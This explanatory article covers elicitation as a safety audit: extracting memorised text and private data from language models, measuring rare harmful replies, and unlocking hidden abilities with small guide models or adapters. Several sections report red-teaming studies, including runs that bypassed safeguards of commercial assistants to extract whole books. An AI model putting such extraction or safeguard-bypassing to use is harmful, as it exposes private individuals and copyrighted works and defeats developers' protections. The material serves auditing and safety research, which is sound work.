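# Using small models to draw memorised private data and toxic outputs from language models: elicitation as a safety audit

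## What can a language model hold that ordinary testing does not show?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text, and the models can retain parts of it, such as passages of a novel, song lyrics or somebody's phone number. They can also produce abusive or dangerous replies that almost never appear in normal use. In a routine safety test, testers ask a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions and read one answer to each, which misses much of this material. Auditors look for it with elicitation methods, which bring out text, behaviour or abilities that a model does not show by default. Many of these methods depend on a small trained component, such as a second language model that writes the test questions.

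### How a model produces text

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). The model computes these probabilities using a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the predictions fit the training text.

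The model only produces probabilities for the next token. A separate decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time, apart from small differences between machines. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" may lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another.

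Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the chance that a whole passage comes out. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call this the generation probability. For a prompt p and a continuation y of n tokens it is

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Whether a model reproduces a passage can depend on the decoding rule. In an invented example, a passage has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 given the ones before it. Sampling returns the exact passage in about six runs out of ten, because 0.99 multiplied by itself over 50 tokens is about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, sampling returns it in only about one run in two hundred. Greedy decoding returns it every time in both cases, because it always picks the most probable token. But if one token has a probability of 0.4, just below that of another token,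 and the rest stay at 0.99, greedy decoding never produces the passage, while sampling still does in about one run out of four. A tester who used only greedy decoding would wrongly conclude that the model does not hold the passage.

A model's output also depends on its stage of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. Pre-training on an enormous amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer and penalises those they do not. An assistant trained for safety answers questions and declines many harmful requests. Finally, the developer combines the model with other components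 to make a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the GPT-5 model with web access, a chat interface and content processing.

Each layer can hide something that testing the layer beneath would show. A filter in the product may stop a passage from reaching users even though, as Lemley and Cooper point out, the model has memorised it. An audit result therefore applies only to the layer tested.

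### Text that stays in the weights

The word "memorised" has caused much confusion, including in court. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish three terms that people often conflate. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction is when a user intentionally gets the model to produce such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user intended it.

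Memorisation is a property of the model's weights, fixed during training, while extraction and regurgitation happen when somebody runs the model. The model gives a memorised passage an unusually high probability. Nobody can currently locate a passage in the weights, so researchers mostly study memorisation by trying to extract text.

The distinction matters in the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper showed GPT-4 continuing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and not how people normally use the product. The economist Tyler Cowen went further and compared the model to a toothpick. If you measure a toothpick finely enough and turn its length into binary and then into English, you can find today's front page in it. On that view, the prompt supplies all of the article's text and the model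 contains none of it.

The toothpick argument fails when the prompt is short. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a snippet of its opening. The snippet was too short to supply the book's text, so the text must have come from the weights. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although it was also in the training data. The model wrote a different story, but it named the book's hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. So a model can learn facts about a text without holding the text itself.

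A failed extraction does not show that the text is absent from the model, since another prompt or decoding rule might have produced it. Reproducing a passage also does not always count as extraction, because the model may be copying it from the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, it repeated text from outside its training data just as readily as text from inside.

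### Replies that are merely improbable

Ordinary testing can also miss harmful behaviour. A model trained for safety may refuse a harmful request nearly every time but comply once in several thousand attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this on five safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 plainly harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no tricks in the wording, and recorded one greedy reply to each. They then sampled 10,000 replies per request and had a judge model mark the harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy replies were harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but with 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

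The judge could also make a mistake on any of the ten thousand tries, and one false alarm is enough to count a request as failed. But if the judge erred equally often on every model, false alarms could explain at most the 17.9 per cent seen with Olmo-3-7B, so most of the Llama result would have to be real.

Rates this low matter because deployed models answer so many queries. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will give one harmful reply a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63 per cent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that a sampled reply to it shows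 the behaviour being tested for. A tester can therefore miss a failure by never asking the query that has a high elicitation probability, or by asking a query with a low one too few times.

Memorised text and toxic replies call for different kinds of evidence. An auditor can check for memorised text by comparing the output with its source and counting the differences, and then has only to decide how close a near-exact copy must be. Somebody has to judge whether a reply is toxic, because there is no original to compare it with. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) includes a judge prompt with a five-point scale, from 1 for hate speech, threats and insults to 5 for polite and factual replies. Condescension scores 2 and clumsy rudeness 3, so the share of replies counted as toxic depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

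People disagree about such cases even when they only have to label a reply harmful or safe, as annotators did for *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people. Their agreement averaged 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For replies that expressed pity, it was 0.09. Among the replies on which both annotators agreed, 17.5 per cent were labelled harmful. After another rater settled the disputed replies, 23.6 per cent of the whole set was labelled harmful. Using a model as the judge does not remove this problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares automated harm labels across several languages and concludes that absolute harm rates depend on the evaluator. A toxicity rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and its threshold.

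### Elicitation, audits and access

Safety testers often use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's abilities. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, for instance with better prompts, outside tools or a choice among several answers. The guide cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. In a wider sense, elicitation also covers unwanted text and behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two types that match the two kinds of hidden material. In string elicitation the model must produce one exact text, and in rubric elicitation it must produce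 any reply that another model judges to meet a written description.

Elicitation becomes part of an audit when someone does it systematically and against criteria set beforehand. This roughly follows the definition of auditing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024). The paper distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation being audited, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, who work without being hired by it. The model being audited is called the target model.

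How much an auditor can find depends on what the developer lets them touch. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow the terms for this from software testing:

- **Text only (black-box access).** The auditor sends prompts and reads replies. To estimate a probability they have to sample many times and count, which becomes hopeless for very rare events.
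- **Output probabilities (a form of grey-box access).** The auditor also sees the probability of each token, and can calculate the generation probability of a passage directly. That works even for a passage so improbable that no affordable amount of sampling would ever produce it.
- **Weights (white-box access).** The auditor can inspect everything inside the model and train it further. They can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in any number would alter the output, and so can train new components against the target.

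Access to the training data also matters when testing for memorisation, because without it an auditor often has to guess which passages the model saw. Casper and colleagues class this as "outside-the-box" access, along with access to documentation and source code.

Outside evaluators frequently get only the first level of access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe access as inconsistent and short. For example, two outside bodies had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Companies have reason to be cautious, since an outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from token probabilities alone. Cen and Alur regard text-only access as the minimum any auditor should have, though not always enough.

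### What counts as a small component

"Small model" can refer to three different tools. One is an auditor model, a language model that writes prompts for the target. In an early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and a classifier checked the answers. The procedure found tens of thousands of offensive replies, as well as leaked private training data.

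Another tool is a set of trained numbers added to a target model whose own weights stay fixed. An adapter adds these numbers inside the model. A soft prompt is a learned sequence of vectors that goes before the input, where words would normally go. A soft prompt of twenty vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has about 82,000 numbers in total, while Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion weights. Training an adapter or a soft prompt normally requires access to the target's weights, whereas an auditor model can work through text alone.

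The remaining tool is a small model that steers a larger one as it writes, by combining the two models' next-token scores. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results on six reasoning benchmarks by a relative 21.5 per cent, without training the larger model.

The most obvious reason to use tools like these is that human testers are expensive, which limits how many test questions they write and how varied those are. Automated tests can also lack variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a prompt-writing model rewarded only for success tends to produce much the same test repeatedly, and proposes an extra reward for novelty. Some tools can also be reused. Li and colleagues train their prompt-writing model once, on many goals together,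 so that it can propose prompts for a new goal without a fresh search. Some methods also save time by making rare outputs common enough to measure. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately altered copy of the target model, correct for the alteration mathematically, and match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Some auditor models are large, however. Jones and colleagues generated their test queries with a specially tuned version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, among other models. Results from an auditor as large as its target do not show that a model a twentieth of the size would find the same failures.

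## How is memorised text extracted, and how is it counted?

Extracting memorised text does not require a trained auditor model. In the earliest work on large language models, researchers let the model write freely and searched its output for training text. Later researchers gave the model the beginning of a known training passage and checked whether it produced the rest. They have also changed how they count successes, from a yes or no to a probability, and from counting only exact copies to also counting copies with a few words changed.

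### Free sampling

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. A third of the samples started from an empty prompt, a third from an empty prompt with extra randomness in the first few tokens, and a third from a few words of web text. Nearly all of the output was of no interest, so the researchers needed a way to choose which samples to check.

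A model gives memorised text a high probability, but it also gives a high probability to very predictable text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or one phrase repeated many times. When the researchers ranked the empty-prompt samples by probability alone, only 9 of the 100 they checked contained memorised text. They also scored each sample with a much smaller version of GPT-2. The smaller model can memorise less text but can still predict repetitive text, so a sample that gets a high probability only from the large model is a good candidate. Of 100 candidates chosen this way, 41 contained memorised text. When they instead compared the large model's score with the output of an ordinary file-compression program, 59 out of 100 did.

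The researchers checked 1,800 candidates by searching the web and then, with OpenAI's help, the training data. They confirmed 604 as memorised. Most were text such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but some contained private individuals' contact details. The researchers also recovered a complete source code file of 1,450 lines by letting the model continue from one sample.

These 604 samples are about 0.1 per cent of everything GPT-2 wrote, but the researchers checked only 1,800 samples, so the true share is probably higher. How much GPT-2 reproduced also depended on the prompt. Given just the opening digits of pi, it got the first 25 digits right, but it got the first 799 right when the prompt also named the number.

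Carlini and colleagues also found early signs that larger models memorise more and that repeated text is more likely to be memorised. One document in the training data listed the same web addresses repeatedly. The full-sized GPT-2 produced every address they tested that appeared at least 33 times. Given the same prompt, the smallest version, with about 120 million weights, produced none of them.

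### The prefix-suffix test

Free sampling can show that a model has memorised some text, but it is a poor way to estimate how much, because the tester sees only what the model happened to produce. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) started from the training data instead. They split a passage into a prefix and a suffix, gave the model the prefix and let it continue by greedy decoding. They counted the passage as extractable if the model produced the suffix exactly.

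The usual version of this test today splits 100 tokens of training text into two halves, each roughly 25 to 40 words long, depending on the text. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. It suits base models and requires the tester to have the training passage, or at least a good guess at it.

The change of method greatly raised the estimates. The roughly 600 passages extracted from GPT-2 made up about 0.00000015 per cent of its training data, which is a lower bound on how much it had memorised. With the prefix-suffix test, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. GPT-J is about four times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, but not millions of times more, so most of the gap must come from the test.

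The same study measured how memorisation changes with three factors, using the GPT-Neo family of models, which includes GPT-J:

- **Model size.** Making the model ten times larger raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. GPT-2 models, trained on different data, showed no such growth on the same passages, so the larger models were not simply better at guessing.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage appeared in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it. Some passages came out after only a few repetitions, so removing duplicates from the data helps but does not solve the problem.
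- **Prompt length.** With 50 tokens of context, the largest model completed 33 per cent of the test passages. With 450 tokens, it completed 65 per cent.

The researchers deliberately filled this sample with repeated passages, so its percentages are a poor guide to the training data as a whole. The trends are more informative. The effect of prompt length matters most to an auditor, because a model may not reproduce a memorised passage until it is given enough of the text before it. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a proper privacy audit probably has to prompt the model with its own training data.

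### From a yes or no to a probability

The prefix-suffix test checks one greedy output per passage, but chatbot users usually get sampled replies and can ask the same thing many times. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore replaced the test's yes-or-no result with the probability that the model generates the suffix.

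The tester can compute this number without sampling. They feed the model the whole passage, both prefix and suffix, and record the probability it gave each suffix token based on all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives p, the probability that one sampled attempt will produce the exact suffix. This requires a single run of the model, so it takes about as much compute as the greedy test.

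From p it is easy to work out what happens over many attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(suffix appears at least once in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, p was about 0.61 at 0.99 per token, so two attempts give an 84 per cent chance of seeing the text. At 0.9 per token, p was only about 0.005, but 100 attempts still give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success, and 580 attempts give about 95 per cent. Solving the formula for n gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen chance of success, q:

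n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

An auditor can compare this number with the query budget, which is the number of attempts an attacker could afford or the developer's usage limits would allow.

Hayes and colleagues give an example of a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open model, that greedy decoding misses. The first 36 tokens of the suffix were all the model's top choice, so greedy decoding reproduced them. The next correct token was only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the text diverged from the original. With the correct token there, it would have completed the passage, because every remaining token was again the top choice. Under sampling, the model produces the exact suffix 16.2 per cent of the time, so 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once.

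The researchers ran both tests on 10,000 emails from the failed energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. Greedy decoding missed most of the emails that sampling could extract. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the 10,000, while sampling could extract at most 9.04 per cent with unlimited attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how much memorised text a user could extract in a few attempts. If an email counts as extractable only when the user has at least an even chance of getting it, Pythia 2.8B's extraction rate reaches the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per email. If success must be almost certain, it takes more than 169.

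A developer who compares two models by greedy score alone can choose the one that leaks more under sampling. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate on the Enron emails under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. But GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling, at every number of attempts the researchers compared.

Hayes and colleagues do not recommend a particular number of attempts or chance of success, because the right choice depends on what might leak. A stock phrase that appears once in a thousand attempts hardly matters, but a credit card number that appears as rarely might, since a thief can check each guess elsewhere. Given enough attempts, a model will also eventually produce some text that was not in its training data. As Cooper and colleagues argue, a match is evidence of memorisation only if the model gives comparable unseen text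 a clearly lower probability.

### Copies with a few changes

All of these counts require an exact copy. If a model reproduces a paragraph but adds a space after a dash, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the two versions are much the same for privacy and copyright.

Near-verbatim extraction allows for small changes. The tester chooses a tolerance, such as five edits in a 50-token suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The tester then measures the total probability of all versions within that tolerance. This is much harder to compute than the probability of one exact text because there are so many versions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ by only one or two replaced tokens.

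The tester could instead sample from the model many times and count the near-copies. But if the near-copies have a combined probability of 1 per cent, the tester needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the combined probability is 0.1 per cent, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way that takes much less computation. Beam search is a decoding method that follows several possible continuations at once. At each step it extends all of them with likely next tokens and keeps only the most probable results. The researchers kept 20 at a time, then added up the probabilities of the finished texts that fell within the tolerance. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

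The sum is a guaranteed minimum, because the search may drop some near-copies but the probability of each one it keeps is exact. For memorised text it usually misses little, because beam search concentrates on texts that rarely depart from the model's top choice. A 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent must average at least about 0.87 per token and can depart from the top choice at most nine times. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search recovered about 89 per cent of the probability that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples.

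Another passage from the novel shows how much exact matching can miss. Llama 1 13B, one of Meta's open models, produces the exact suffix with a probability of 0.14. Its greedy continuation differs slightly from that suffix, so the ordinary test counts the passage as not extracted. If near-copies also count, the probability is at least 0.72, about five times as high.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. One greedy attempt per passage reproduced 0.61 per cent of them exactly and 1.62 per cent within five edits. Counting every passage with a generation probability of at least 0.1 per cent raised these figures to 1.42 and 2.57 per cent. The most generous count was therefore about four times the strictest, for the same model and text. All the rates were close to zero on Wikipedia text that dated from after OLMo's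 training ended.

Including near-copies adds more passages to the count for larger models. Cooper and colleagues counted the passages of *The Great Gatsby* that reach the 0.1 per cent threshold only if near-copies are included, and found 76 for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the larger model could not produce the exact text, because the sampling rule picked only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The near-copies differed from the original mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor grammar. The researchers suggest that the models may have been trained on several editions of the novel.

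### Two hundred books

Average rates like these are a poor guide to any particular work. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages picked at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training, but it has memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. A court deciding whether a model contains a copy of a novel needs the figure for that novel.

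Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose half of the books at random from Books3. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they ran the prefix-suffix test on a 100-token passage, moved ten characters forward and ran it again, repeating this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. The study took the equivalent of 394 days of computing on one graphics processor.

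They summed up each book with a measure called extraction coverage:

coverage(τ) = characters inside at least one suffix with p ≥ τ, divided by all characters in the book

Here τ is the lowest generation probability that counts as a success. The main results set τ at 0.1 per cent, which means the model generates the text once in a thousand attempts on average. In books published after the Llama models were trained, only copyright notices and well-known quotations reached that level.

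Coverage was below 2 per cent for most of the 200 books, even in the models that memorised most. But it was far higher for some books, and it could differ greatly between models for the same book. The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for three models trained on Books3.

| Model | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
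| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96 per cent of the book. For over two fifths of the text, someone with the right prefix would need only about two attempts to extract a passage (last column). By contrast, coverage of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4 per cent in every model.

Model size explains only part of the difference in how much models memorise. The text memorised by Llama 3.1 70B covers 49.1 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. The developers of DeepSeek and Qwen have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so their training data may have contained less of the book. But Meta trained every generation of Llama on Books3, and newer versions generally memorised more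 than older ones of the same size. Training choices other than whether to include a book must therefore also affect how much of it a model memorises.

Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix, as the 2022 experiments would suggest. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rises from about 12.5 per cent with the standard 50 tokens to nearly 80 per cent with 800. A model can therefore score low on the standard test and still have memorised a great deal of text. The researchers could not extract some parts of the books at any prefix length they tried.

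A book can have high coverage even if nobody could extract it from the model in one go. In the sliding test, every suffix has its own prefix from the real book, so a person would need at least half of the text to obtain the other half. To test whether the model could reproduce the book without this help, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue by beam search, using its own output as the prompt for each new stretch. This produced the near-exact copy mentioned earlier.

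The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. The differences were mostly in spacing, capital letters and the marking of italics, plus an occasional missing line. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers helped it by inserting the next chapter heading. They call the result an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Deployed assistants

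The assistants that most people use are harder to test than the models discussed so far, which researchers can run themselves. Assistants answer in conversation instead of continuing a text, so the prefix-suffix test mostly fails on them even when they have memorised the passage. Outside testers also seldom see token probabilities or get to choose the decoding method, so they can usually report only the assistant's output and what it cost to obtain.

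In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and similar products by undoing the effect of safety training. Developers had hoped that this training would largely prevent extraction.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models of 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, after bypassing the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word and in the right order. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

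| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The costs cover the repeated requests for more text, but not the initial attempts to get a model started. They depend on each company's prices and on the number of requests, which was 480 for Claude and 31 for GPT-4.1. A private person could afford even the most expensive run, though it costs far more than the paperback. For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues note that the longest exact string in Nasr and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT 3.5 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or less than a thousand words.

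The table does not rank the four models by risk, since each row is a single run with settings that the researchers tuned to extract as much text as possible from that model. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so the run does not show how much of the rest it has memorised.

*Harry Potter* was also among the books recovered most fully. The researchers tried thirteen books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, but most runs recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. From Claude they recovered over 94 per cent of each of four books: *Harry Potter*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. From all four models, they recovered nothing of Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War* or of a novel from July 2025, which they included as a check because it appeared after all four models' training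 data ended.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words, and the extraction cost $42.36. The models also wrote many pages of new text using the books' characters and plots, which the researchers did not count.

The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025 and informed the four companies on 9 September. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when they checked again 90 days later.

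## How can a small model or adapter unlock abilities that a large model does not show?

A language model can have abilities it does not show, just as it can have memorised text it does not reproduce. It may fail a maths problem when asked directly, but solve it after a change too small to contain much mathematics. Researchers mostly study this on harmless tasks such as school maths and trivia, where they can check answers automatically. They either steer the large model with a small one or train a few numbers inside it. They then have to work out whether the ability was already in the large model or came from the small component.

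### Borrowing the effect of training

Training a model with 70 billion weights is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if the developer keeps the weights secret. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, train a small model instead and transfer the effect to the large one. Their method, proxy-tuning, works on the scores that a model turns into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

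At every step, the researchers run three models on the same text: the large model, a small model that has had further training (the tuned version), and the same small model without it. They then add the difference between the two small models to the large model's scores:

P(next token) = softmax[ s(large) + s(small, tuned) − s(small, untuned) ]

In an invented example, somebody asks a large base model for the capital of Australia. The model will probably continue with another quiz question, beginning with "What", instead of answering. The table assumes that only three tokens are possible.

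| Next token | Large model's score | Small tuned | Small untuned | Combined score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 25% | 81% |
| Sydney | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6% | 18% |
| What | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 69% | 1% |

On its own, the small tuned model would answer "Sydney" 72 per cent of the time. But tuning raised its scores for both cities by the same amount and lowered its score for "What". The change in scores therefore favours giving an answer without favouring Sydney over the correct city, and the large model's own scores favour the correct one.

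Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Meta's Llama 2 models. They used the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-weight model to steer base models with 13 and 70 billion weights, then compared the results with Meta's chat versions of those larger models. Proxy-tuning closed 91 per cent of the gap between base and chat model at 13 billion weights and 88 per cent at 70 billion, on average across five measures of instruction following, maths, toxicity and truthfulness.

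Results varied widely between tests. The 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on open-ended instructions rose from 3.7 to 88.0 per cent, close to the chat model's 90.4. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, which closed only about half the gap to the chat model's 51.8. On misleading questions, the steered model gave truthful answers more often than the chat model (92.3 against 85.8 per cent). Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct training damages.

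Proxy-tuning works with grey-box access to the large model's scores, although the models must share a vocabulary. A version of it even worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when only the five most probable tokens were visible at each step.

Their experiments with programming show why a tester should also test the small model alone. The small tuned model was Llama 2 7B with further training on code. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on two programming tests from 33.7 to 65.7 per cent and from 26.2 to 42.8 per cent. The small model scored 68.9 and 53.6 per cent by itself, so the larger model added nothing useful, and the gains are not evidence that it had a hidden ability.

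### A small reasoning model as guide

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* applies the same formula to long reasoning, where a model writes out its working, checks it and goes back to correct mistakes. The target was Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model not specially trained for long reasoning. The guide was a model with 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The guide might, for example, raise the score of "Wait", a word that often begins a correction.

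The researchers, who call the method ThinkLogit, tested it on six benchmarks and took the average accuracy over eight answers to each problem.

| Benchmark | Guide alone | Target alone | Target with guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 16.2% | 14.6% | 22.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 18.8% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| AMC 2023 (competition maths) | 51.2% | 57.2% | 62.2% |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5% | 44.7% | 55.3% |
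| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 28.9% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 48.3% | 54.1% |

The guide raised the target's average score from 35.0 per cent alone to 42.5 per cent, which is the relative gain of 21.5 per cent mentioned earlier. Two other versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, with all their weights trained for reasoning, averaged 51.7 and 60.2 per cent. The guide therefore closed 45 and 30 per cent of the gap to them, respectively.

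On AIME 2025, the target with its guide did barely better than the guide alone, so most of that gain could come from the guide's own ability. The science questions are better evidence of a hidden ability in the target, because the two together scored almost 13 points more than the guide alone and 5 more than the target alone.

Longer answers alone do not explain the gains. When the researchers made the target keep writing by inserting "Wait" wherever it would have stopped, it often just repeated its conclusion, and extending its answers further did not make them more accurate.

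In a second version, they trained the guide further on 10,000 pairs of answers to maths problems. Each pair had one answer from the guide and one from the target, and only one of the two was correct. This raised the relative gain over the target alone to 24.2 per cent. The improvement was in maths and science, while the programming score fell slightly, from 54.1 to 52.4 per cent.

### How few numbers are enough

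A guide model with 1.5 billion weights can hold considerable mathematical knowledge, so it may be supplying the ability itself rather than unlocking it in the large model. Researchers can largely rule out this explanation by making the trained component tiny. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully trained one can be closed by training only a few of the model's weights. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap. Closing 95 per cent of it took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny share of a model with billions. The share of the gap closed follows an S-shaped curve as more weights are trained. This pattern held across model families, model sizes, subjects and task formats, including for models already trained to reason.

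In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an adapter with 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The adapter starts with a fixed set of possible changes to the model's layers, and training only adjusts the strength of each one. The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its final answer was right. The adapter raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent, and a version with 120 trained numbers raised it to 95.

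Part of this gain may come from how the untrained model was tested. Another comparison in the same paper takes its baseline from a different research group, and there the untrained model already scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K. But the gains on harder problems are larger. Across six maths tests, the average was 40.3 per cent for the untrained model, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion weights. Training just 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement from full training.

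Training 16 numbers gave the smaller Qwen2.5-3B less than a third of its possible improvement. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training, which would make it unusually easy to improve. They tested only maths, so the result may not hold for other subjects.

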